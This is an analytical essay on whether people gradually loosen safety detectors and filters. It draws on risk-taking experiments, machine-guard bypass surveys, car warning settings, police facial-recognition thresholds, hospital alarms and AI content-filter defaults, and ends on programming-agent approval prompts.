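Work by Erev's own group also contains evidence against drift. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), people chose repeatedly between a safe option, a moderately risky one and a very risky one. The risky options usually gave good payoffs but had a 3 or 6 percent chance of an "accident" that lost 20 points. After every choice, participants saw the payoffs from all three options.

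In the first experiment, people slowly took fewer risks over 100 rounds. In all four versions of the second, the share of safe choices roughly doubled after the first 25 rounds, for example from 28 to 56 percent in the version where the safe option did best. These people became more careful with experience, but they had accidents fairly often, saw them immediately and bore the loss themselves. None of those conditions holds for most misses by a chat filter.

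Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, reanalysed the same data and questioned whether people draw small samples at all. They fitted a simpler model in which each person keeps a running estimate of how good an option is and moves it toward each new outcome. If Q is the estimate, R the latest outcome and α the learning rate, the new estimate is (1 − α)Q + αR. An outcome from ten rounds ago keeps about a third of its original weight when α is 0.1 and practically none when α is 0.9. This model predicted the group results about as well as the small-sample models did.

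When a learning model was fitted to each of 246 people separately, almost nobody resembled the average. About 32 percent had learning rates above 0.85, so only their last one or two outcomes affected their choices. Another 64 percent had rates below 0.15 and took even distant outcomes into account. Most people with long memories learned to choose the safe option, while most with short memories kept taking whichever risk usually paid best. In the versions of the game that charged people for using the moderately risky option, the short-memory group averaged 3.1 accidents and the long-memory group 1.8.

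For a filter that misses 1 in several thousand requests, it makes little difference which model is right, because under either one the user almost never experiences a miss. For more common harms, it matters a great deal who can change the filter. If these shares held for a company's staff, which nobody has tested, the chance that a single administrator had a short memory would be about one in three. With three administrators who could each change the filter, the chance that at least one had a short memory would be 69 percent.

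Plonsky and colleagues report a much bleaker result from a game for groups of four. The reckless choice earned 1 point 98 percent of the time and otherwise lost 60. The responsible choice lost nothing if everyone made it, but exposed the player to the same loss of 60 if anyone else was reckless. Over 60 rounds, players who had read a full description of the payoffs chose recklessly 91 percent of the time. Complacency explains only part of this, because once one member of the group is reckless, the responsible choice loses more on average than the reckless one, so it makes sense to join in. Something similar could happen in a company where one department exempts itself from a filter. If the harm then reaches every department, the others have less reason to put up with false alarms.

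### Loosening is easy and stays in place

Tightening a filter with a slider is as easy as loosening it, so low effort alone would not push settings in one direction. But a false alarm gives the user an immediate reason to loosen the filter, and often a button for doing it, while nothing later reminds the user to change the setting back.

People fail to restore protection even when they favour it. *Seat Belt Reminders*, from Sweden's transport administration (Trafikverket), describes a 1999 study in which only 2.5 percent of drivers who didn't wear seat belts were opposed to them. The most common reasons they gave were that the trip was short or that they had forgotten. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (2020), an experimental paper on security updates, the cost of updating varied, and many participants behaved as if they planned to update when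 the cost was low and then forgot. An administrator who switches off a filter during a busy week, meaning to restore it later, may forget in the same way.

A filter is more likely to be loosened when several people share its controls. If each of them can add exemptions and nobody is responsible for removing them, the filter's strictness will come to depend on whoever is most bothered by false alarms. This can happen even if the others disagree with that person, as long as they leave the exemptions in place.

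The factory survey shows that people often restore protection. Respondents estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27 percent of machines. Workers restored the safeguard after a particular task on 17 percent, nearly two-thirds of the affected machines, and bypassed it permanently on the other 10 percent. A worker who bypasses a guard to clear a jam can restore it once the jam is cleared. False alarms from a filter usually continue, which is a reason to expect that more of the changes to filters will be permanent. Software could let an exemption expire, and where it does, it matters much less that users seldom undo a loosening, because the protection returns without their action.

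### What keeps filters strict

The simplest reason users don't loosen a filter is inertia. Many never open the settings, so a strict default can last for years. But inertia can also preserve a looser setting. Users who tolerate the default for six months and then loosen it once may leave it that way for the same reason. The paper on security updates recommends asking people to choose a standing policy before they gain experience, when they still take rare events seriously. For a filter, users would decide how strict it should be, and under what conditions that can change, before the first false alarm.

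Incidents can also lead users to tighten a filter. In the data that Spektor and Wulff analysed, the odds of choosing the safe option more than doubled in both groups immediately after an accident. The effect had gone by the following round for people with short memories, but a weaker effect remained two rounds later for the others. Erev reports that in other experiments, people's likelihood of making the choice that would have avoided a rare loss was lowest three rounds after the loss and highest 11 to 16 rounds after it. He and his colleagues suggest that this happens because people look for sequences and have few past experiences resembling the moments just after a loss.

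The two findings disagree about timing, and rounds in a button-pressing game can't be converted into days in an office. Neither suggests that one bad incident will keep a user cautious indefinitely. A tightening will last longer if someone writes it into the settings while the user is still cautious, because people tend to leave settings as they are.

People can also start to count more things as harmful when harmful things become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of coloured dots and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, they began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject innocuous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers had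 warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

A moderator who reviews flagged messages might react the same way. As serious threats become less common, the moderator would start to count milder messages as threats, judge more alerts correct and feel less need to loosen the filter. This is a good reason to doubt that familiarity always makes people laxer, but it applies much less to someone whose own work the filter keeps interrupting than to people whose job is to judge cases. The effect may also weaken once the filter is loosened, because a looser filter flags fewer harmless messages, so real threats make up a larger share of what the moderator sees.

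Professional liability makes the user bear part of the harm from misses. If a hospital has to pay when a muted alert leads to a death, its own best setting moves closer to the one that is best for everyone, and fear of a lawsuit may lead it to choose an even stricter one. Liability has little effect when nobody can trace the harm to the setting, as when one abusive message gets through among millions. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee compliance. German managers are responsible for preventing bypassing, yet 51 percent of respondents to the factory survey said that bypassing had happened with a superior's knowledge.

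Frequent supervision may work better than severe punishment. Kahneman and Tversky's result suggests that a rare but heavy fine would deter people more than a frequent small one with the same expected cost. Erev argues that experience reverses this, because people who repeatedly break a rule without being fined come to act as if they never will be. Briefly asking people each month why an exemption still exists might therefore deter them more than a remote chance of dismissal.

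Strictness can also backfire. In the first experiment by Yakobi and colleagues, a moderate charge for using the moderately risky option cut the accident rate from 1.9 to 1.4 percent. Doubling the charge raised the rate to 1.8 percent, because many people switched to the very risky option, which carried no charge. When the safe option was less attractive, the accident rate was higher under the doubled charge (3.6 percent) than under the moderate one (2.5 percent), even after 25 rounds of practice. If a provider makes it hard to adjust a filter's threshold slightly but easy to turn the filter off, users may end up with less protection overall.

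Making the careful choice more pleasant can reduce reckless choices. Plonsky and colleagues added a third option to their group game, representing a health app that usually saved users a little time but occasionally wasted a lot of it. Although this option was worse on average than acting responsibly, participants chose it 62 percent of the time, and reckless choices fell from 91 to 16 percent. In nursing homes, the share of employees using a contact-tracing app more than tripled when the app also began to save them a little time each day, and usage stayed high for at least four weeks. A filter that regularly saves users work, perhaps by drafting the report on a flagged message, would have a similar advantage over one that only interrupts them.

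### Scoring the incentive to bypass a guard

Machine-safety engineers have a method for predicting where people will remove protection. Manufacturing AUTOMATION, a trade magazine, explains that workers and employers bypass a guard because they expect to gain something, and an engineer who finds out what it is may be able to remove the motive. ISO 14119, the international standard for guards that stop a machine when they open, requires designers to consider this motive. The research institute behind the factory survey publishes a matrix for assessing it and, according to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, has developed a web application for the same purpose.

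The assessor lists the tasks people do on a machine, including setup, normal production, clearing faults and cleaning, and checks whether the machine has an operating mode that lets a worker do each one with the protection working. The assessor then rates what the worker would gain from a bypass, such as more speed, a better view or less effort. If nobody can do a necessary task with the guard in place, the incentive to bypass it is very strong, and the remedy is usually to redesign the machine. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) also attributes much of the bypassing to machines with no safe way to set them up or find faults.

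The method doesn't predict how many people will act on an incentive, and the surveys are the main evidence on that question. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) questioned about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines in detail. The experts estimated that bypassing affected at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines. The later survey's estimate of 27 percent suggests an improvement. Of its respondents, 57 percent thought that bypassing had become less common over ten years, while 19 percent thought it had become more common.

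The ten-point fall is uncertain because both percentages are experts' impressions, taken from two different groups. It is also unclear what the earlier figure measures, since KANBrief applies it to protective devices and not to machines. But the direction of the change counts against the view that protection always erodes. Between the two surveys, new rules required manufacturers and operators to reduce the incentives for bypassing, which may have helped.

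Managers' tolerance of bypassing also appears to matter. Where superiors tolerated it, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. For permanent bypasses, the estimates were 11 percent where superiors tolerated bypassing and 6 percent elsewhere. Tolerance may cause bypassing, or managers may have given up objecting because the machines are impossible to use otherwise. Stefan Otto, a machine-safety expert at the institute, told EUROGIP in *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has devices that are both easy to use and hard to bypass.

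The task-by-task analysis carries over well to software. Someone assessing a chat filter can list the tasks its users need to do and check whether the filter makes any legitimate ones impossible. If a tool for novelists has no setting for fiction, its developer can only get a murder scene written by switching off the whole category. The provider's own conduct probably also matters in software. In the factory survey, 21 percent of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees bypass safeguards while installing or servicing a machine, and a consultant who switches off a filter to make a demonstration run smoothly sets the same example.

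Other parts of the comparison fail. Workers bypass guards even though they risk their own hands, while someone who loosens a filter usually risks harm to a stranger, so the factory figures could understate the problem for filters. But bypassing a guard is generally against the rules, whereas the provider allows the filter changes discussed here, and many of them are corrections. A bypassed guard affects one machine at a time, and a passing supervisor may spot it. A changed filter can affect every customer at once and looks the same from outside, but software can automatically record each change, unlike a taped-down door switch.

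### Six determinants, applied to one deployment

The evidence above points to six features of a deployment that someone can check before giving users control of the filter. No study has validated them as a scale or estimated their relative weights.

| Determinant | Loosening is more likely when | Loosening is less likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Alert precision | Most alerts are false and interrupt someone | Most alerts are right or cost little to handle |
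| Visibility of misses | Misses surface late or never | Users see misses soon and fairly often |
| Who bears the misses | Outsiders do | The person who sets the filter does |
| Effort to change | An alert offers a quick way to silence it | A change takes some thought, but the off switch is no easier |
| Persistence | A change lasts until someone remembers it | A change expires or comes up for renewal |
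| Supervision | Managers tolerate changes or see only complaints | Someone regularly asks about each change |

A hypothetical online marketplace for used furniture has a filter that holds messages that look fraudulent. Its users send 20,000 messages a day, 20 of them fraudulent. The filter holds 300, including 15 of the fraudulent ones, and moderators release the other 285 by hand.

Only 5 percent of the alerts are right, so a moderator who thinks back over the last 13 held messages has a slightly better than even chance of finding no fraud among them. Honest sellers complain within minutes that their messages haven't arrived, but the five fraudulent messages that get through each day never appear in the moderators' queue. A defrauded buyer bears the loss, finds out when the item doesn't arrive, and probably calls the bank rather than the marketplace. The marketplace does lose its commission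 when an impatient seller gives up.

The marketplace has to ask the provider to change the threshold. But a moderator can exempt a phrase with two clicks from the screen that shows a held message, and the exemption has no end date. The team leader gets a daily count of complaints but no list of exemptions.

All six determinants suggest that users will loosen the filter, and the effort required suggests that they will probably do so by adding exemptions rather than changing the threshold. Suppose a moderator exempts a common phrase about deposits, which frees 40 honest messages a day and lets through three more fraudulent ones, or about 13 honest messages for each fraudulent one. This weakens the filter if letting through a fraudulent message does more harm on average than delaying 13 honest ones, which seems very likely if even a small fraction of fraudulent messages succeed. The change will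 look like a clear improvement to the moderator because complaints will drop the same afternoon.

If the marketplace began to refund defrauded buyers, scams the filter missed would show up as losses in its accounts, and its finance department would have a reason to want a stricter filter. The moderators would still see only the complaints, so their behaviour would change little unless someone traced refunds back to the exemptions that had let the messages through.

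## What users of specialised systems have done with their settings

Modern cars offer a real test of the ideas in the imaginary furniture marketplace example. A driver has several detectors in the same car and can usually switch each one off. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an imminent crash with the vehicle ahead, often with automatic braking as a backup. Lane departure warning beeps, or shakes the seat or steering wheel, when the car leaves its lane without the indicator on. The driver notices every false alarm and is likely to be hurt in a crash that either system misses, though passengers and other road users may be hurt too.

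### One warning off, another left on

Lane warnings interrupt drivers much more often than collision warnings do, because many people change lanes without signalling. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, checked the settings of cars that came in for servicing. Automotive Fleet's *Honda's Lane Departure Warning* reports an early count of 184 Hondas at two dealerships in Virginia. Only one had forward collision warning off, but two-thirds had lane departure warning off. Both figures come from the same cars and drivers, so a general dislike of warnings can't explain the gap.

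*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) extended the count to 983 vehicles from nine makers. In 2016, 51 percent had their lane systems on, compared with 93 percent for front crash prevention and 99 percent for blind-spot monitoring. Owners who had their lane systems off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary. Warning systems that vibrated were on somewhat more often than those that made a sound, at 54 percent compared with 46 percent, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017).

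Drivers may have been right to rank front crash prevention above lane warnings. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) cites estimates that collision warning with automatic braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by up to half, while lane warnings cut lane-departure crashes by 3 to 11 percent. A driver who turns off only the lane warnings therefore loses much less protection than the number of disabled systems suggests. The loss still matters, because lane systems could be relevant to as many as 23 percent of fatal crashes.

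Most optional settings in the 2016 cars were still at the factory default. Drivers tended to leave a system alone or switch it off, and few fine-tuned it. Drift requires many small adjustments, so it is unlikely to appear in these cars.

### Do drivers give up on warnings over time?

One result from 2016 looks like gradual loosening, because cars with higher mileage were less likely to have their lane system on. Perhaps drivers lose patience at different times and turn the system off, so the share of cars with it on falls slowly even though each driver makes a single abrupt change. Or people who drive a lot may differ from people who don't.

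The later observations help separate these explanations. Cox and her colleagues recorded the settings of 2,384 cars, model years 2017 to 2023, at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, in the late summer and autumn of 2023. They looked only at systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car, and excluded cars with fewer than 100 miles because their owners had hardly had time to form a preference. With the maker, the type of system and the driver's age and sex held constant, the lane system was 2 percent less likely to be on for each extra 10,000 miles the car had been driven, but 2 percent more likely for each extra year of the car's age.

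The two effects cancel for a car driven 10,000 miles a year. These cars had been driven roughly 11,000 to 13,000 miles a year, judging by their model years and average mileage, which implies an annual decline of less than 1 percent. The mileage effect therefore seems to reflect differences between drivers more than changes in the same driver over time. If two cars are the same age, the one with more miles has a driver who drives more each year and hears more warnings.

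The raw figures also suggest that owners did not steadily switch their systems off. Lane systems were on in 84 percent of the 2023 models and 89 percent of the 2018 models, though only 79 percent of the 2017 models. If owners had steadily switched them off, the newest cars should have had the highest rate. The systems were on in 89 percent of used cars and 87 percent of cars still with their first owner, a difference that was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other factors. Steady switching off should have given used cars the lower rate, since a buyer inherits whatever setting the last owner left.

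Each car was observed only once, so the data don't show how individual drivers changed their settings over time. Newer models also differ from older ones in design as well as age. A driver who switches the warning off for a winding road and back on for the motorway would be recorded with whichever setting the car had on arrival. The customers were mostly urban, and the area is richer and better educated than the country as a whole.

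Crash recorders provide data that don't depend on who visits a dealership. In a study of crashed Hondas by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, which Cox and colleagues cite, about twice as many cars had the collision system on as had the lane warning on. NHTSA cautions that the study covers one make and didn't ask why drivers had chosen their settings. The study confirms the gap between the two systems but, like the dealership data, shows settings at only one point in time.

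### Why more lane systems were on in 2023

In the 2023 sample, 87 percent of lane systems were on, up from 51 percent in the earlier study. That rise overstates how much drivers changed their behaviour, because about 60 percent of the cars in the 2023 sample were Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners rarely switch these systems off. Among cars from the other four makers, 73 percent of the systems were on. The rate still rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo, the three makers with a meaningful number of cars in both studies.

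| Maker | Cars observed | Lane system on | Main alert besides a visual one | How drivers switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | Vibration or sound, as the driver prefers | Button or menu, by model |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | Vibration | Button or menu, by model |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | Vibration | Button |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu, by model |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | Sound | Button |
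| Kia | 41 | 56% | Sound | Button |

Carmakers changed their lane-departure systems between the two studies. Nearly all the 2023 cars could gently steer or brake back into the lane instead of only warning the driver, compared with 44 percent of those in 2016. Most had replaced the beep with a vibration. In about half, drivers had to go through a menu to switch the system off, whereas nearly every model in the earlier study had a button for it.

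IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the decline in opting out to both better design and growing acceptance of such systems. The data can't show how much each contributed, but they suggest that making the systems harder to turn off wasn't the main reason. Systems turned off through a menu were 15 percent more likely to be on, after adjusting for manufacturer. But an easy off switch does little harm when drivers don't want to use it. Of 452 Mazdas in which one press of a button turned the system off until someone turned it back on, only 1 percent had it off.

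Intermediate settings may also have kept some protection in place. Among the Fords, 42 percent had the warning on but the steering correction off, and 22 percent had both off. Some drivers in the first group might have turned both off if the only alternative had been to keep both on, although the factory setting could also explain part of the 42 percent.

Owners of Ford's F-150 pickup can also have a good reason to turn off a safety system. Ford lets them disable front crash prevention because they may fit equipment such as a snow plough to the bumper, and 14 percent of the 96 trucks observed had it off. The setting alone doesn't show whether these owners turned it off because the detector didn't suit a truck with a plough or because they were tired of the warnings. In the second case, they gave up one of the truck's most effective safety systems.

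### Speed warnings that nobody switched off

Seven in ten cars with a speed warning had the visual alert on, but only 14 percent of those that could also sound an alert had the sound on. Many of the other 86 percent probably left the factory with the sound off. The owner's manual for one Mazda model shows that, by default, the car displays the speed limit and the warning is off. Of the 164 Mazdas observed, 77 percent had that setting and 2 percent had the sound on. If Mazda's other models have the same default, the company chose the weaker protection and most of these owners never changed it.

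Some drivers chose their own thresholds, and their choices differed by type of alert. Of those with only a visual warning, about 70 percent had it set to appear as soon as they exceeded the limit, which is also the factory setting on the Hondas and Mazdas for which Cox and colleagues had manuals. Of those with the sound on, 53 percent used that setting, and more than a quarter allowed themselves at least 10 miles per hour over the limit. Apparently, drivers will accept an audible alert if it goes off less often.

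Drivers who loosen a speed alert could be correcting a setting that was too strict. In a survey the researchers cite, 80 percent of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 miles per hour over the limit, but only 30 percent would accept one at 1 or 2 over. In a separate trial, an alert set at 8 miles per hour over the limit reduced the time drivers spent above that speed, as well as the time they spent more than 20 over. A looser alarm that stays on may therefore prevent more dangerous speeding than a strict one that drivers silence. The same allowance is more dangerous on a residential street, because the risk of killing a pedestrian rises sharply between 25 and 35 miles per hour, and pedestrians have no say in the setting.

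### Police who wanted more matches

In British police searches of custody photos, the pressure was for more alerts. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the system returns stored photos that resemble it closely enough to pass a threshold. The Home Office bought the algorithm from the company Cognitec, and the National Police Chiefs' Council set the threshold for every force.

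The council raised that threshold in 2024 to reduce bias, but forces complained and it restored the earlier setting within weeks. Wilding and Boffey date the warning about bias to September and the reversal to a month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which describes a later inspection, reports that the council informed chief constables in November and lowered the threshold again the same month.

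An officer whose search returns nothing notices at once and may count it as a failure of the tool, even if the suspect isn't in the database. The officer can dismiss a false match in a few moments, but if nobody does, the person in the photo bears the consequences. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the algorithm for the Home Office, likewise notes in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) that errors that vary between groups don't directly affect the unknown suspect but can affect people whose pictures are in the database. Misses therefore affect police more than false alarms do, which leads police to want more alerts.

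British police ran 252,798 of these searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month, according to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). If 56 percent of searches returned possible matches, about 11,800 a month would give investigators a possible lead. At 14 percent, about 2,900 would.

The laboratory's test can't show how many of the lost matches were correct, which is the important question. The test used 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.9 percent of searches where that person was in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, it still found the right person in 91.9 percent of those searches, and it produced no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database. At 0.8, false matches appeared in 0.04 percent of searches for absent white subjects, 4.0 percent for absent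 Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for absent Black subjects. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

On these numbers, a high threshold would remove nearly all the false matches and few of the correct ones, so most of the matches the police lost would have been false. But the volunteers' photos were generally clear. Real suspects appear in grainy footage, where even a correct match may score poorly, so the police may have lost many good leads too. The laboratory notes that operators may need to tune the threshold to the quality of their images. The national database is also about 100 times the size of the test one, so it contains far more strangers who could resemble a suspect.

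The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the operational setting the algorithm found the right person in over 99 percent of test searches where a match existed. At a threshold of 0.9 it did so in only 91.9 percent, so the police must be using a lower threshold.

### What the police relied on instead of a threshold

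The argument for the lower setting is that the software only suggests names. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and both look for other evidence before anyone acts. If those checks work, a lower threshold could be right for everyone, not only the police, because a false match wastes a little time while a missed match could leave a rapist unidentified.

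In 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined whether the checks work. It reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update describes a Home Office survey of 779 database users, in which nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third wrongly thought that a match meets the legal standard for identifying someone, or weren't sure.

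Supervision was also patchy. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports police chiefs' figures showing that 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had met a requirement to audit at least 1 percent of their search records. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't open the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none.

The inspectors also found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the technology contributed to investigations. The complaint that led to the threshold being reversed was therefore about the number of leads, not how many were correct. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 people from images in the year to March 2025, of whom software identified 2,126 and humans the rest. The former detective who obtained these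 figures has a stake in the comparison, because he founded a police unit of people with exceptional memories for faces. Still, the figures suggest that investigators have other ways to identify people, so losing a software match doesn't always mean losing the case.

The evidence of harm is also incomplete. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. The case of Alvi Choudhury, 26, came later. Officers arrested him at his home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours. His case doesn't show that a higher threshold would have prevented the arrest. The inspectors couldn't establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

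The forces that lost leads could lobby the council within weeks. People outside the police who might have objected to the reversal didn't know about the problem, and the people in the photos didn't know there was a decision to contest. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The association of police and crime commissioners, APCC (2025), said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

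### A better algorithm, and rules still to come

The Home Office expects to avoid the trade-off by replacing the algorithm. It has bought one from another company, Idemia, that it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. In December 2025 it planned operational tests for early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that police should get the new algorithm in 2027, about three years after the council learned of the bias. Meanwhile, the Home Office and police chiefs told the regulator that they were managing the old algorithm's bias through extra training, oversight reports and equality assessments, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. That plan relies heavily on training, but few users could remember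 having any.

A government consultation on the law closed in February 2026. The government now plans legislation that would require independent evidence that the technology doesn't discriminate, and a regulator that can pause deployments. The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, most with deadlines in 2027. For now, police can still set their own thresholds.

Not all users choose lax settings. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that in July 2024 the Metropolitan Police raised its threshold for live cameras, which scan passers-by in the street, from a minimum of 0.6 to 0.64, in line with the National Physical Laboratory's recommendation. South Wales Police uses the same figure and allows a lower one only with a full written rationale.

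Users may be responding to the errors they experience, which would explain the difference between live cameras and database searches. A false match from a live camera leads officers to stop an innocent person in public, and that person can protest on the spot. In a database search, the false match is one face in a list on a screen. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two uses also differ in their algorithms and in how much public scrutiny they attract.

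### Hospital alarms

False alarms interrupt hospital staff, as they do drivers, but patients are harmed when an alarm misses a problem. Staff should therefore feel more pressure than drivers to loosen their settings. When the Mayo Clinic's neonatal unit loosened its oxygen alarm, it eliminated nine alarms per patient-hour. Of the alarms the team watched that stopped on their own, one had required action for every 43 that hadn't. If the eliminated alarms would have required action at the same rate, each baby lost roughly one useful alarm every five hours.

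The true loss was probably smaller, because widening the range and lengthening the delay mostly removes alarms for brief, shallow dips. Clinicians can still use the figure to debate whether the change was a correction. It was if missing one such alarm does less harm than sounding 43 needless ones, including the risk that nurses exhausted by them will respond slowly to the next emergency.

The other intensive care unit deliberately changed its settings twice, in 2014 and 2016. These changes don't amount to a drift, but they could be the start of one if each new team treated the latest setting as normal and relaxed it a little further.

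The Kenyan nurses who left the upper oxygen limit on kept the default despite good reason to change it, as did the Mazda owners who left their speed alerts silent.

### Few slides and many jumps

None of these cases shows users loosening a detector gradually and unintentionally over years. The fall in lane warnings with mileage comes closest, but the 2023 data suggest that much of it reflects who drives the most. A driver who turns off a beeping lane warning makes one decision, perhaps on impulse, though the car may save it as a permanent setting. Whether that decision weakens protection depends on how well the system works, and drivers mostly kept the ones that worked well.

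The police reversal was also a single decision, and the police chiefs who made it knew it would bring the bias back. It may have been a justified correction for the sake of victims, but the police had no count of correct and false matches to show this, and they relied on human checks that few forces were auditing for quality. Those who remove a known protection for other people should have to prove that the change is justified, and the police chiefs haven't. The case for calling the Mayo Clinic's changes corrections is much stronger, because the team measured the effects on the babies as well as on the alarms.

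This record may still understate drift. A lane warning has an off switch and perhaps two or three levels, so its settings have little room to change gradually, whereas a list of exemptions can grow one entry at a time. Abrupt changes are also easier to discover. Journalists learned of the police reversal because somebody had written down the decision and the reasons for it, but a slow accumulation of exemptions may never come up at a meeting.

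## What users of general-purpose AI have done with their settings

The same general-purpose AI model may serve novelists, banks and schools, so providers let customers change many of the safety filters. Providers differ mainly in which default settings they choose and how much of the protection they let customers remove.

### The controls on offer

Developers who build applications on Google's Gemini models can set a threshold for each of five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and prompts designed to get round the filters. They can choose a different threshold for every request. Whatever thresholds they choose, Google blocks content that endangers children, and its enterprise platform also filters personally identifiable information.

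Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, filters violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can choose how severe content must be before a filter blocks it, but customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, or to have it label harmful content without blocking it. Only "managed" customers can apply for approval, and in December 2025 Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers, so a new customer could loosen the filters but not remove them.

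The workplace chat service Slack lets workspace owners and administrators choose how strict the filter is, but not the employees who use its AI features. Slack's reasons for loosening the filter are that it can block legitimate questions about company policy and searches for security information. The strictest setting also aims to stop people from profiling employees, for example by performance, but an employee whom a manager wants to profile can't choose it.

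| Provider | Settings, strictest first | Default | Who can switch the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Block most, block some, block few, off | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | Any developer |
| Microsoft | Block from low, medium or high severity; label only; no filter | Medium | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Slack | Maximum, default, none | Default | Owners and administrators |

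Slack's "none" removes only the content filters. Its other protections stay on, including one that blocks links to phishing sites.

Deployers can also pass a provider's controls on to their own customers. Customer.io, whose software helps companies write and send marketing messages, uses Gemini for tasks such as suggesting subject lines. According to its announcement, *Add guardrails to the content AI creates*, account administrators can adjust filtering using Gemini's four main categories and thresholds, but filtering is off by default. A company that never changes these settings therefore gets no filtering because of choices Google and Customer.io made.

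Google, Microsoft and Slack don't report in this documentation how many customers use each setting. We can't tell from it whether developers who start with a strict chat filter loosen it over time.

### How Google's default became "off"

In one of the best-documented cases of a chat filter being loosened, Google itself made the change. It used to block content with a medium or high probability of harm by default. When it released Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Gemini 1.5 Flash-002 on 24 September 2024, it stopped applying the adjustable filters to them by default. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) explained in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that this let developers choose the configuration that suited them best. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change.

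Google then extended the new default to other models. In November 2025, it listed "block none" as the default for its newer stable models and "block some" for the rest. Another sentence on the same page still described the old default, so a developer who read only that sentence would have thought the filter was on. The default is now "off" for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

Google has also changed its explanation for the default, which it now attributes to the model's "inherent safety", meaning that the model rarely produces harmful content even without a filter. This could justify a looser filter, because a filter has less to catch when the model declines most harmful requests. Whether it justifies having no filter depends on how many of those requests it declines.

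Suppose the hypothetical chat filter with a d′ of 2 works behind a model that declines 90 percent of harmful requests. Only one request in 10,000 then leads to harm unless the filter acts, and the best setting for everyone has a likelihood ratio of about 20. The expected loss per 1,000 requests is about 41 with the filter on and 50 with it off. If the model declines 99 percent, the loss is about 4.9 with the filter and 5 without it, so the filter is hardly worth having. This calculation may overstate the filter's benefit, because the requests that get past a well-trained model may also be the hardest for a filter to recognise.

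Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick reported that the 2024 models refused fewer requests than before while still meeting Google's content standards, but they gave no figures for how much harmful content the models produced without filters. The change may well have been a correction for most applications, but developers had to rely on Google's account or run their own tests.

Developers who had chosen a threshold themselves could still be affected by a model upgrade. On Google's support forum, a developer called ChrisMICDUP described using the same code to send the same message, which contained strong swearing and a threat to kill, to the old and new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The old version stopped and rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content. The new one rated it low for harassment and negligible for dangerous content. Someone who replied attributed the difference to a change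 in the filter, since Google doesn't give its filters version numbers separate from the model's. This is one person's report about one message, but it gives developers a reason to retest a filter after every model upgrade, even if the settings haven't changed.

The default also limits what a count of settings could show. Developers using Gemini start with the filter off and can only tighten it, so a survey that found thousands of unfiltered Gemini applications would mostly measure Google's choice. Microsoft's filter starts at medium, so a looser setting on its platform would show that the customer had decided to loosen it.

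### Prompts that ask about everything

Much better evidence on what users do comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, the agent by default asked for approval before every command and file change.

Approval prompts appear for harmless and dangerous commands alike, so the user has to tell which are dangerous, a job that a classifier would otherwise do. Nearly every prompt is a false alarm, as it would be with a filter whose threshold was set so low that it reacted to everything. People may treat a content filter that acts on one request in a hundred quite differently.

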